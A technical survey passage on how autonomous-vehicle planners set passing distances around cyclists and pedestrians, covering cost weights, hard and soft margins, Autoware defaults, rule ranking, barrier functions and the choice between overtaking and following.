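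Newer designs have taken different routes to the same goal. De Groot and colleagues rely on their cap on collision probability, whereas *MC-Risk* (2026) describes a "risk field" around each pedestrian or cyclist that planners can use as a cost. Directly beside a person who isn't moving sideways, and leaving aside a correction for forward motion, it has the form

$$\frac{H}{(d/\delta)^2+1}$$

where H is the strength and δ the sideways width. The field stretches in the direction in which the person is moving, and its centre shifts ahead of them in proportion to their speed. This suits a pedestrian who is about to step into the car's path. Far away, the cost falls with the square of the distance, but close to the person it levels off like a sigmoid, so this design also needs a hard limit for very small gaps.

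### Adding the speed of the pass

None of the formulas above includes the car's speed, and adding up clearance costs over time can even reward a faster pass. In the reference case, the car spends 0.7 seconds beside the cyclist at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 30 km/h. With the same gap, the slower pass therefore accumulates about 2.7 times as much clearance cost, although most cyclists would prefer it.

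One solution is to score a trajectory by its worst moment instead of the sum of all moments. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) does this by looking for the controls that make the lowest value along the trajectory as high as possible. It aims for the car to pass at a reasonable distance and speed while reaching its destination quickly. The paper describes current self-driving software as too cautious around cyclists and human drivers as often too aggressive.

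Another solution is to make the required gap depend on speed. *Method for Using Lateral Motion to Optimize Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phillips, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted to Uber's former self-driving subsidiary UATC, illustrates this with a car passing an object at the same distance at two speeds, with 5 mph labelled good and 10 mph labelled bad. The gap can also depend on the type of object, the type of road and the number of lanes. Engineers can write the required gap as a formula, store it in a table or have a trained model choose it.

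The patent gives four feet (1.2 m) as an example of the buffer for overtaking a bicycle. It also lists the competing costs: a path that stays behind the bicycle makes little progress, one that passes too close requires the car to slow down, and one that leaves the lane incurs a lane-boundary cost. The best path moves over just far enough for the car to keep its speed without leaving the lane. In the reference case, the four-foot buffer requires a shift of 0.47 m, which fits comfortably within the lane.

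If a planner applies a fixed penalty for entering the buffer, the car can keep the full four feet (1.2 m), because going even slightly inside incurs the whole penalty. But when every possible path enters the buffer, a pass at 1.1 m gets the same penalty as one at 0.3 m. The planner therefore needs a second penalty inside the buffer that increases as the passing distance shrinks.

For a squared shortfall, the simplest change is to replace the fixed D with a target that rises with speed. The target d*(v) rises only above 50 km/h, so it rewards slowing down for a car on a fast road but not for a bus that can leave only 1 m at 50 km/h. A target proportional to speed, set to 1.5 m at 50 km/h, would fall to 1 m at 33 km/h, so the bus could eliminate its shortfall by slowing down. At walking pace this target would require almost no gap, so it also needs a fixed minimum.

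The weights must then make the planner prefer the lower speed. Slowing from 50 to 33 km/h adds about 21 to the squared progress term at each point and removes a squared clearance shortfall of only 0.25, so the clearance weight must be at least 86 times the progress weight before the slower pass scores better than the faster one at a given point. That ratio could easily seem excessive to someone looking only at the two weights.

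### Charging for the approach

*Techniques for Navigating an Autonomous Vehicle Based on Perceived Risk* (2022), a patent application, takes a different approach. It keeps the car within sideways and speed limits that are meant to guarantee safety, then adds a cost for how risky the path feels. For each side of the car, the cost is:

$$w\,\lambda\,\max(-\dot d,\ 0)^2$$

Here ḋ is the rate at which the gap is growing, so the cost applies only when the gap is shrinking. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes the perceived risk on that side. It can vary along the road, and the inventors suggest learning it from human driving or from measurements such as passengers' heart rates. The rate also includes the other road user's movement, so a pedestrian walking towards the car adds a higher cost than a car moving away.

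This formula can't replace an ordinary clearance term, because a car that goes straight past the cyclist at 0.75 m keeps a constant sideways gap and gets no penalty. It is useful at the end of the manoeuvre, when the lane term pulls the car back towards the middle of the lane. Moving back 0.75 m in one second gets three times the penalty of doing so in three seconds. The planner in *RALTPER* (2024) behaves similarly without this penalty. In a simulated narrow lane, it moves away from an unpredictable pedestrian and doesn't return quickly to the centre after passing.

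The inventors are mainly concerned with the person inside the car, who may grab the wheel if a manoeuvre feels dangerous. Passengers can see that the car is about to move over, while a cyclist may only hear it approaching from behind. A λ based on passengers' heart rates could therefore be low in situations that frighten cyclists.

Companies rarely publish their cost functions, so patents are useful evidence of how developers frame the problem. But they don't show that any car on the road uses the described method. The details in their examples also tend to be optional. Phillips and colleagues write that a buffer "can" depend on speed, wording that also covers a planner with a fixed buffer.

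### When the weights interact

Many problems with clearance terms come from changes elsewhere in the cost function. Suppose the clearance weight w is 4q and the car leaves a cyclist a gap of 1.35 m. If passengers complain that the car wanders in its lane, an engineer may double q. With w unchanged, the gap then falls to 1.25 m.

Adjusting the weights is routine. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports test runs that ended with the vehicle slightly to the side of its reference path, and notes that tuning the weights would readily correct this. The correction could leave a cyclist less room if the tuning doesn't include a test of the passing distance.

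Changing the weights can strongly affect a manoeuvre. The racing planner in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) switches to different weights when it starts to overtake, which reduced the peak steering rate in a simulated overtake from 0.11 to 0.036 radians per second. Switching by situation could also help on ordinary roads, for example by lowering q near a cyclist. However, the result would then depend on recognising the situation in time, and engineers would have to test every set of weights separately.

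*End2Race* (2025), also about racing, combines a reward for speed with a penalty related to a clearance threshold of 0.5 m. The penalty has a weight of 5, chosen empirically. A weight chosen this way is valid for the speeds, track and other terms used in the experiment.

Several minor terms can also combine to weaken the effect of a more important one. Suppose the engineer adds two terms that grow with the square of the sideways shift, one for comfort and one for closeness to the far lane line, each with the same weight as q. Each is a quarter as strong as the clearance term, but adding both to the original lane term reduces the gap from 1.35 m to 1.18 m.

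*Systems and Methods for Costing Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvers* (Subramanian, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), another UATC application, proposes an automatic check for this problem. Engineers first write rules for how the costs should relate to each other. One rule is that every safety cost must outweigh any combination of secondary costs, such as those for jerky movement or slow progress. The software then calculates the costs of test manoeuvres and reports any rule that the weights break. It can repeat the check after every code change or each time the car starts, and can search for new weights that satisfy all the rules.

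The check depends on which costs the engineers classify as safety. In the application, interference with other road users and closeness to lane markings are both safety costs. These conflict in the reference case, because a gap of 1.5 m puts the far side of the car on the lane line, where the lane cost is high. A car passing cyclists would need a rule that ranks interference above lane departure, and the application gives an example of one. A successful check also covers only the manoeuvres in the test set.

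### People on both sides and wrong labels

If the car is centred between two people, each 0.75 m away, the clearance term pushes it equally in both directions. The car stays in the middle however high the clearance weight is, and each person gets half the target distance. The clearance term therefore has to be able to influence the car's speed as well.

When the groups are unequal, the clearance each gets depends on how the planner combines their costs. Best and colleagues add up the proximity costs of all neighbours, and *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), a method for finding dangerous situations in driving data, also sums the risks from all surrounding road users. With a sum, three people standing close together on the right count three times as much as one person on the left. If they all start 0.75 m from the car and w is 4q, the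 car moves left until the group has 1.10 m and the single person has 0.40 m.

The method of Seccamonte and colleagues avoids this result. It considers only the most constraining person on each side and limits the variable s to what the worse side allows. The car therefore gains nothing by giving the group more room at the expense of the lone pedestrian, and stays in the middle. However, the controller treats a crowd and a single person alike, even though a crowd is more likely to include somebody who steps into the road.

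Separate settings for each class of road user also create a problem because they rely on the software classifying road users correctly. Suppose the target is 1.5 m for a cyclist and 1.0 m for a car, with w at 4q. If the software mistakes the cyclist for a car, the gap drops from 1.35 m to 0.95 m. If the label keeps changing from one scan to the next, the target changes too, and the self-driving car may weave. Best and colleagues assumed perfect sensing, so their simulations couldn't show either effect.

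A planner can reduce the damage by using the probabilities behind the label. If the software assigns a 60% probability to the object being a cyclist and 40% to it being a car, weighting the two clearance costs by those probabilities gives a gap of 1.28 m. Using the larger target whenever a cyclist is a realistic possibility gives the full 1.35 m and also stops the target from jumping. An object that the software detects but can't identify should get the cyclist's target too, although the car will then sometimes move over a few tenths of a metre for a bin or a traffic cone.

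## Setting minimum margins and ranking the rules

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed or comfort can always outweigh the loss of clearance from a closer pass. Engineers can prevent this by writing a minimum margin into the planner as a constraint. They can also rank the rules, so that the planner compares delay and comfort only between plans that leave the cyclist the same room.

### Hard and soft margins

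A hard margin of 1.0 m makes the planner reject every trajectory that passes the cyclist closer than that, whatever it would save. A soft margin uses a slack variable, an extra number s that the optimiser chooses at each point of the trajectory:

$$d \ge D - s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

Here d is the gap and D is the target. The planner adds a penalty, ρs or ρs², to the total cost. The optimiser sets s equal to the shortfall, because a smaller value would break the constraint and a larger one would raise the total cost. A soft margin is therefore equivalent to the clearance cost.

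Engineers can combine a penalty with a hard margin. When a centred car would pass at 0.1 m, a squared penalty with equal weights moves it out to only 0.8 m. Adding a hard margin of 1.0 m moves it out another 0.2 m, or rules out the pass if there isn't enough space.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses slack variables for a large set of driving rules. Its planner, W-SQP, a research prototype from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sorts nine groups of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency), with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 on the squared slacks. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. The planner can violate even collision avoidance, though the penalty is very large. Hajieghrary and colleagues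 acknowledge that a linear penalty above a certain weight would satisfy the rules exactly whenever that is possible, but they chose squared penalties because these made their solver more reliable.

W-SQP has no term for the passing distance to cyclists, although one of the rules used to score it covers that distance. Its only related objective is to keep the car's centre 3.0 m from the centres of other road users. For a car 2.0 m wide and a handlebar 0.6 m wide, this leaves a gap of 1.7 m when the centres are level, but only about 0.9 m when the cyclist is 2 m ahead of the car's centre, near the front bumper. In 150 simulated scenarios, W-SQP met the passing rule on 98.9% of time steps, and the recorded human drivers met it on 99.3%. Time steps with no cyclist nearby count as compliant, so actual passes are hard to judge from either figure.

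### The margins in Autoware

Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents the default margins for steering around stopped objects. The module's target distance is a hard margin plus a soft margin. When space is short, it reduces the soft margin, to zero if necessary.

| Stopped object | Hard margin | Soft margin | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
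| Bicycle | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
| Parked car | 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Other stopped car | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Unidentified object | −0.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |

A parked car has a larger hard margin than a bicycle because its doors may open and people may get out. The margins also change between versions, so engineers need to check the parameter file of the version they install. For example, Autoware's *Tuning planning*, a newer guide, gives 0.5 m as the starting value of the soft margin for cars.

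The module measures the margins from a box around the object, with a buffer of 0.5 m for pedestrians and bicycles. If the detection is exact, a stopped cyclist gets 1.5 m when there is plenty of room and at least 0.8 m when there isn't. The buffer for an unidentified object is only 0.1 m, so its hard margin ends 0.1 m inside the detected shape. If the software fails to recognise a cyclist, this module could guarantee the cyclist no clearance, and other modules would have to prevent a collision.

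The module's options set some of its priorities. By default, if the car is too close to reach the full margin in time, it immediately accepts a smaller one instead of slowing down first. This ranks maintaining speed above keeping the soft margin. An alternative setting lets the car go ahead on its own only if it can leave the expected margin.

A separate rule applies to pedestrians and cyclists less than 2.0 m from a crosswalk. The module assumes they are crossing and never steers around them, because the car should stop for them instead. Someone standing and talking 1.9 m from the crosswalk is therefore assumed to be crossing, while someone 2.1 m away is not. The distance is hard-coded, so engineers can't change it in the parameter file.

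One example in the tuning guide goes further, with avoidance of pedestrians switched off altogether. The engineers didn't want their small vehicle, which had a cruising speed of 15 km/h on a university campus, to steer around the many people on foot. Stopping may well be better than weaving through a crowd at that speed. But Autoware's obstacle stop module reacts only to objects within a set sideways distance of the planned path. In the guide, this distance is 0.3 m for recognised objects and 0.6 m for raw laser points. A person standing 0.7 m from the side of the vehicle therefore triggers neither a swerve nor a stop, although a separate module may slow the vehicle down.

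None of these margins apply to the moving cyclist in the reference case. Autoware's *Avoidance module for dynamic objects* describes a separate module, still under development, that is meant to keep 0.8 m from moving obstacles and can shift the path by at most 0.5 m. Even the maximum shift would leave 1.25 m between the vehicle and the cyclist. For pedestrians, the module prioritizes avoiding abrupt steering over keeping a safe distance. Autoware has no module for leaving the lane to pass moving objects.

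### Allowing for uncertainty

A planner that needs a real gap of D has to plan for a larger one, because its estimate of the cyclist's position is imperfect and becomes less certain further into the future. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it can aim for:

$$D_{\text{plan}} = D + z\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + (\sigma_u t)^2}$$

In this formula, σ_p is the error in position, σ_u is the uncertainty in the cyclist's sideways speed, t is how many seconds ahead the planner is predicting, and z is the number of standard deviations to cover. With a minimum of 1.0 m, a position error of 0.1 m, an uncertainty of 0.2 m/s and z equal to 2, the planner must aim for a margin of 2.6 m around a cyclist whom the car will reach in four seconds. The reference lane has room for only 1.5 m, so the pass doesn't appear possible until about 1.1 seconds before the car draws level. By then it is too late to brake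 if the car can't complete the pass, so a cautious planner would never overtake.

The mistake is to assume that a cyclist who starts drifting keeps drifting. If the uncertainty from drift levels off at 0.2 m because cyclists steer back, the planner needs 1.45 m and the car has just enough room to pass within its lane.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead weighs several possible futures separately. In one example, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on a pavement. There is a 98% chance that they all stay there, and three other scenarios share the remaining 2%. One option is to keep going at 15 m/s but move over by 1 m, which avoids a collision even if someone steps out.

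Measurement errors can make a planner switch repeatedly between passing and not passing. For example, if it passes only when it can leave 0.65 m and the measured space varies between 0.63 m and 0.67 m, its decision may change every tenth of a second. A Baidu patent, *Dual Buffer System to Ensure a Stable Nudge for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Zhu, 2022), solves this with two buffers. The planner requires about 0.7 m if the obstacle is new or the last decision was not to pass it, and about 0.6 m if the last decision was to pass. In the example, the car would therefore keep to its last decision.

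The smaller buffer protects the cyclist during the pass. The patent uses the same two distances for a boulder, a pedestrian and a bicycle. Under a 1 m passing law, an engineer could set the distances to 1.0 m and 1.1 m, but would need to separate them further if the measurements varied by more than 10 cm.

### Ranking the rules

A hard margin doesn't distinguish between trajectories above the limit, and it doesn't help the planner choose when all of them fall below it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues addressed this with rulebooks, which they used on nuTonomy's cars (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, for example in metres of missing clearance. The order can be partial, so the designers don't have to rank every pair of rules.

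Minimum-violation planning chooses the plan that breaks the most important rules the least. With a complete ranking, the planner compares plans lexicographically, one rule at a time from the top. It finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, discards every trajectory with a larger violation, and repeats this for the next rule. The ordinary cost function then chooses among the remaining trajectories. A ranking with three levels takes four optimisations in every planning cycle.

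For example, plan A passes a cyclist with 0.3 m less than the target distance and causes no delay. Plan B leaves the full distance but delays the vehicle by 12 seconds. With weights of 20 per metre and 1 per second, A's penalty is 6 and B's is 12, so a planner that minimises the weighted sum picks A. A planner that ranks clearance first picks B. Raising the clearance weight above 40 per metre would also make the weighted-sum planner pick B, but a longer delay could then reverse its choice, which cannot happen when clearance is ranked first.

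This strictness can also produce absurd choices. If plan A falls 1 cm short of the required clearance and plan B takes a minute longer, the planner still picks B, even though the sensors can't reliably measure a difference of 1 cm. The usual fix is to add a tolerance. If shortfalls of up to 5 cm count as zero, the two plans tie on clearance and the planner picks the faster one. When the legal minimum is 1.5 m, the planner should aim for 1.55 m so that the tolerance doesn't permit an illegal pass.

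The tolerance has to be measured from the smallest shortfall among all the plans, not between each pair of plans. Suppose three plans fall 0, 4 and 8 cm short of the minimum margin and cause delays of 60, 30 and 0 seconds. If any two plans within 5 cm of each other tie and the shorter delay breaks the tie, the 4 cm plan beats the 0 cm plan, the 8 cm plan beats the 4 cm plan, and the 0 cm plan beats the 8 cm plan, so no plan wins. If the planner keeps every plan within 5 cm of the smallest shortfall and then compares delays, it discards the 8 cm plan and chooses the 4 cm one.

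Deciding where clearance belongs in the ranking is harder. The rulebook used for scoring W-SQP puts passing distance to cyclists on its top level, together with collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and puts collisions with vehicles one level below. Its required passing distance is about 2.7 m at 50 km/h, if the speed in its formula is in metres per second. At that speed, a planner that followed this order literally would hit an oncoming car rather than pass a cyclist at 2.6 m. W-SQP avoids this by putting both kinds of collision in one tier.

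A sensible ranking would split the passing distance into two parts. The gap needed to avoid contact would rank alongside collisions, and the extra room for the cyclist's comfort would rank below all collisions but above delay. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing planners, also has separate rules, one against hitting vulnerable road users and two for keeping a distance from them, on and off the road.

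Tests of ranking so far have been small and run in simulation. With its four tiers ranked, W-SQP's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the human drivers. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap grew to 0.91 points, and when they raised all four weights to the highest value, it was 1.03 points. The order therefore seems to matter more than the size of the weights, but the 95% confidence interval for the ranked version runs from 1.07 points below the human drivers to 0.52 above, a range that includes both of the other results.

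W-SQP only approximates a ranking, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows when a weighted sum gives exactly the same plan as solving the rules in order. With squared penalties, no finite weight gives the same plan if a rule restricts it, which is why the car in the reference case never quite reaches 1.5 m. With linear penalties, suitable weights can exist, and engineers can calculate them.

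These weights don't have to be far apart. In nine of eleven types of scenario, the calculated weights for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal, whereas the usual rule of thumb gave 100, 10 and 1. But no single set stayed valid throughout a simulated drive, and most were out of date by the next planning cycle. One suggested approach uses the weighted sum with a monitor that switches to solving the rules in order when the weights stop working, although the monitor missed some of these cases.

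### Barrier functions and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A control barrier function limits how fast the gap may shrink as it approaches the minimum. If h is the room to spare, d − D_min, the controller accepts only commands that satisfy:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

With a minimum of 1.0 m and γ equal to 1 per second, the gap may shrink at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 m, at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1.1 m, and not at all when it is 1.0 m. Engineers can apply this check to the planner's output, so that it changes a command only when necessary. A car can't change its sideways speed instantly, so practical versions must also account for its steering limits.

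The result depends on what the controller assumes about the cyclist. If the gap is 1.2 m and the cyclist is drifting towards the car at 0.5 m/s, the car must move away at 0.3 m/s or more. This works only if the software measures the drift correctly. A more cautious design assumes that the cyclist could drift at 0.5 m/s at any moment. A car going straight ahead must then keep 1.5 m away, even from a cyclist riding straight.

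Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, calculates a minimum gap from the worst behaviour that it considers reasonable. Both road users may accelerate sideways towards each other during a response time ρ, and then each must steer back. The sideways room that each one needs is:

$$R = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(u+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

Here u is the starting speed towards the other road user, a is the maximum sideways acceleration, and b is the minimum deceleration when steering back. The required gap is the sum of the two values of R plus a small allowance for wobble. With a response time of one second and 0.5 m/s² for both a and b, R is 0.5 m for a cyclist riding straight and 1.75 m for one drifting towards the car at 0.5 m/s. A car holding its lane adds only a few centimetres.

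Under these settings, passing within 0.75 m of a cyclist counts as safe if the cyclist is riding straight. The required sideways gap is the same at 30 km/h and 80 km/h because the formula doesn't include forward speed. It also assumes that the cyclist will notice and correct any drift, which a cyclist who has hit a pothole or is falling can't do. The car could then hit the cyclist and bear no blame under the model. Neither method accounts for the law or the cyclist's fear, so the legal passing distance has to be a separate limit. Some planners limit risk instead, which accounts for both the probability of a collision and the likely harm.

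### When no trajectory meets every margin

Each additional limit makes it more likely that no trajectory will satisfy them all. A bus 2.5 m wide can't give a cyclist 1.5 m without leaving the reference lane, but it can stay behind. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no such option if a cyclist swerves into its path 5 m ahead, because it needs 12.4 m to slow to the cyclist's speed. If all the car's margins are hard constraints, the optimiser returns no trajectory in this emergency.

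The planner therefore needs a fallback. W-SQP brakes gently when its solver fails, which happened in 0.58% of planning cycles. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the solver also ran out of time in about 12% of cycles, and W-SQP had to use an unfinished solution. In the worst case, that solution placed the car 15.5 m from where it could physically be a tenth of a second later. The planner corrects such errors by running the chosen steering and acceleration through its model of the vehicle, but this doesn't restore any margins that the unfinished plan broke.

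In Autoware, if there isn't enough room for the hard margin, the avoidance module does nothing and leaves the obstacle to the stop module. With the default values in the two guides, the avoidance module may do nothing when it can't keep 1.0 m from a pedestrian, including the buffer, while the stop module reacts only within 0.3 m. A pedestrian 0.6 m from the car's path could therefore get no response from either module. The avoidance module also doesn't respond to a vehicle that approaches after the car has started to move over.

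*Time Gaps for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a patent application, describes two fallbacks for a buffer measured in time, such as a rule that the car must stay out of any place where a cyclist was or will be within one second. The planner can look for a different path, which the application recommends for a cyclist riding alongside because it makes the car more likely to yield. Or it can let the car enter the buffer with a penalty that rises the further it goes in, which helps the car make progress at junctions.

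A planner with ranked slack variables doesn't need a separate rule for each of these cases. It treats the vehicle's physical limits as hard constraints and can relax every other margin, starting with the lowest rank. For the swerving cyclist, it would relax comfort and lane position first, and use both the brakes and the steering to keep as much of the gap as possible. If the car is already beside the cyclist, holding its speed and moving away may be safer than braking, which would keep it there longer.

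## Deciding whether to pass or wait

If a lane is too narrow for a car to pass a cyclist safely within it, the car can squeeze past anyway, cross the centre line to leave more room, or follow until the road widens. The planner can compare the two ways of passing using only the clearance and lane costs. To compare them with following, it also needs a cost for each second of delay.

### The price of a second

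Suppose the road in the reference case has no cycle lane, and the cyclist's handlebar extends to 1.0 m from the kerb. The lane is still 3.5 m wide and the car 2.0 m, so a car that stays in its lane can leave the cyclist at most 0.5 m. To leave 1.5 m, it has to move 1.0 m into the opposite lane. If the road widens after 200 m, following the cyclist to that point takes 40 seconds instead of 14.4 seconds at 50 km/h, a delay of 25.6 seconds.

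For illustration, suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 20(1.5 − d)² for a gap of d metres and a flat penalty of 15 for crossing the line. The table shows the total penalty for each option at three different weights on time.

| Option | Gap | Cost at 0.3 per second | Cost at 0.7 per second | Cost at 1.0 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow for 200 m | No pass | 7.7 | 17.9 | 25.6 |
| Cross the line | 1.5 m | 15 | 15 | 15 |
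| Pass within the lane | 0.5 m | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The car follows the cyclist until the penalty per second of delay reaches 0.59, which is 15 divided by 25.6. Above that, it crosses the line and passes the cyclist at the full 1.5 m. If its engineers have forbidden crossing, it follows until the penalty reaches 0.78, then passes at 0.5 m. A strict lane rule combined with a high delay penalty therefore produces the close pass. An engineer could easily miss this in testing, because when the cyclist has a separate lane, as in the original reference case, the car can leave 1.5 m without crossing any line.

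A hard margin of 1.0 m would rule out the squeeze, and so would ranking clearance above delay. If crossing were also forbidden, the car would then wait, however long it took.

Engineers may never explicitly set a penalty for lost time, because the progress term already implies one. If that term is the squared difference from a desired speed of 50 km/h, a second lost behind a cyclist at 18 km/h is penalized 2.3 times as much as a second lost behind a tractor at 36 km/h, because the penalty grows with the square of the speed difference while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The term therefore favors passing most strongly when the road user ahead is slowest, and slow road users are often the vulnerable ones.

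The decision also depends on the planning horizon. With a seven-second horizon, like that of the converted Prius, the planner counts at most 4.5 seconds of delay, so it crosses the line only if the penalty per second of delay exceeds about 3.3. Below that, the car stays behind the cyclist for as long as the cyclist is there, because each new plan counts only the next few seconds.

Counting other people's delay has the opposite effect. If five cars are queuing behind and the planner includes their lost time, the car crosses the line once the weight on each second of delay reaches 0.10. If crossing is not allowed, the car squeezes past the cyclist once the weight reaches 0.13. Including the other drivers' delay can therefore leave the cyclist with a metre less room.

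The form of the penalty for crossing the line also affects how much room the cyclist gets. With a flat penalty, there is no advantage in crossing only partway. With a penalty of 15 for each metre over the line, the pass with the lowest total penalty goes 0.63 m over and leaves the cyclist 1.13 m. Neither penalty depends on oncoming traffic, so without a separate check that the opposite lane is clear, the car would cross on a blind bend as readily as on a straight road.

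### How human drivers choose

Researchers distinguish two main ways of overtaking a cyclist. In a flying pass, the driver overtakes without slowing down much, sometimes despite an oncoming vehicle. In an accelerative pass, the driver slows down, lets oncoming traffic go by, and then speeds up to overtake.

*When Is It Safe to Complete an Overtaking Maneuver?* (Rasch, Flannagan and Dozza, 2024) compares passes on a test track with passes on the rural Swedish road where drivers' gaps averaged 1.8 m. On the track, 18 employees of two car-safety suppliers drove at 70 km/h towards a robot cyclist, in some runs with a balloon car approaching in the opposite lane. Of their 104 passes, 77 were flying and 27 accelerative. Of the 82 passes on the rural road, 48 were flying and only three accelerative. In another 26, the driver followed the car in front past the cyclist, which the researchers call piggybacking.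 In the other five, the driver squeezed between the cyclist and an oncoming vehicle.

Piggybacking is a poor example for a planner to follow because the car in front blocks part of the view, and a gap in traffic that was long enough for one car may be too short for two. The numbers are also weak evidence of how often drivers are willing to wait, because many of the drivers met no oncoming traffic and had no reason to wait.

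Waiting makes the eventual pass longer. Suppose the car needs the opposite lane from 10 m behind the cyclist until it is 10 m ahead. At a steady 50 km/h, the pass takes 3.0 seconds. If an oncoming car is also doing 50 km/h, the passing car needs 82 m of clear road. A car that has been following the cyclist at 18 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 5.2 seconds and needs 124 m. Finishing with two seconds to spare adds 56 m in either case. On a winding road, a car that has slowed down behind a cyclist may therefore wait a long time for a long enough gap, even though it could have passed safely at full speed on an earlier straight.

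### For and against following

The main arguments for following a cyclist are safety and the law. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) cites earlier research that overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of severe and fatal injuries to cyclists. A car that stays behind can't sideswipe the cyclist or hit an oncoming car while overtaking. But deciding to wait doesn't prevent rear-end crashes as the driver approaches, which cause the most severe injuries according to Rasch and colleagues. To avoid those, the car still has to notice the cyclist in time.

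The arguments against following are mostly about comfort, delay and how impatient people behave. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied both sides in a series of papers. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. The specialists watched a video of an automated car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited crossing, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting to get to.

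When asked what would happen next and why, specialists who expected the car to follow mostly cited the law and the risk of a collision. Others expected the passenger to lose patience, take the wheel and overtake. If they are right, a car that waits too long may lead an impatient passenger to make the decision instead.

Some specialists also volunteered what the car should do, and only the legal expert said it should stay behind the cyclist. According to the paper, six others favored passing, arguing that a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable, that slow traffic frustrates drivers, and that disrupting the flow can create risk. From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive the guideline that safety always comes first and that the car should obey the law by default, but may break a traffic rule in limited ways when obeying it would defeat more important aims.

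This is weak support for crossing the line. The questions asked for predictions, so most of the 18 never gave a clear recommendation. The empty lane also removed the main danger. Later in the interview, the specialists ranked three options: following, passing closely within the lane, and passing widely across the line. These are the same options as in the worked example, but the paper leaves the rankings for future work.

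The law may also be less strict than the scenario suggests. One specialist pointed out that British drivers may overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph (16 km/h) in such a situation. The cyclist in the worked example is riding at 18 km/h, slightly too fast for this exception. A planner that relied on the exception would need to measure the cyclist's speed accurately.

A car can cause less discomfort without overtaking. Following at 15 m instead of 5 m is less intimidating and loses almost no time. It also gives the car a better view of the road ahead, although the car then needs a longer gap in the traffic to get past.

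### Turning impatience into a score

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft, 2025) turns these arguments into a program that monitors a planner. The program scores, from 0 to 1, how well the car's behaviour serves the interests of the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker, each separately. If any score drops below 0.7, the program triggers replanning and can temporarily lower the penalty for breaking lane rules.

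The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 m of the cyclist. After t seconds, it is:

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}$$

By this formula, the score falls below 0.7 after 11.8 seconds. In the simulation, the program requested a new plan after about 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook through the opposite lane and reached its goal in 18 seconds. Without the program, it followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds.

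The driver's score measures close following rather than delay, so a car that stays 13 m behind the cyclist keeps a perfect score however late it arrives. The score also falls more and more slowly as close following continues. It is down to 0.14 after 20 seconds, so further waiting barely lowers it, whereas a real driver may well become more impatient.

The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 m, and falls further if it stays there for more than five seconds. The part that depends on the distance d is:

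$$R_{\text{distance}} = e^{-0.2\,(8-d)}$$

The supervision paper prints this exponent with the opposite sign, which would make the score rise as the car came closer, but a companion paper gives the correct sign. If d is the gap between the car and the cyclist, a pass at 0.5 m scores 0.22 and a pass at 1.5 m scores 0.27. A frightening pass therefore scores almost the same as one that many passing laws would allow. Both scores are far below 0.7, so even the wider pass would trigger a request for a new plan while the car is beside the cyclist.

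The companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, uses similar scores to compare four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and following. The scenario comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The total score for a trajectory is:

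$$S = B(w)\sum_i w_i S_i$$

Here S_i is person i's average score over the trajectory and w_i is that person's weight. The factor B lowers the total when the weights are unequal and makes it zero if anyone has no weight. B is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four totals by the same number and can't change which trajectory has the highest total.

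With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and following the cyclist scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large-gap pass, and giving more to the policymaker favoured following. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

The formulas probably explain much of the small gap's success. The policymaker's score drops from 1 to 0.82 when the car is a metre over the line. With the 8 m threshold from the supervision paper, widening the gap from 0.5 m to 1.5 m therefore raises the cyclist's score by 0.05 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.18 at the moment of passing. The result could reverse if the cyclist's score fell steeply for gaps under 1.5 m.

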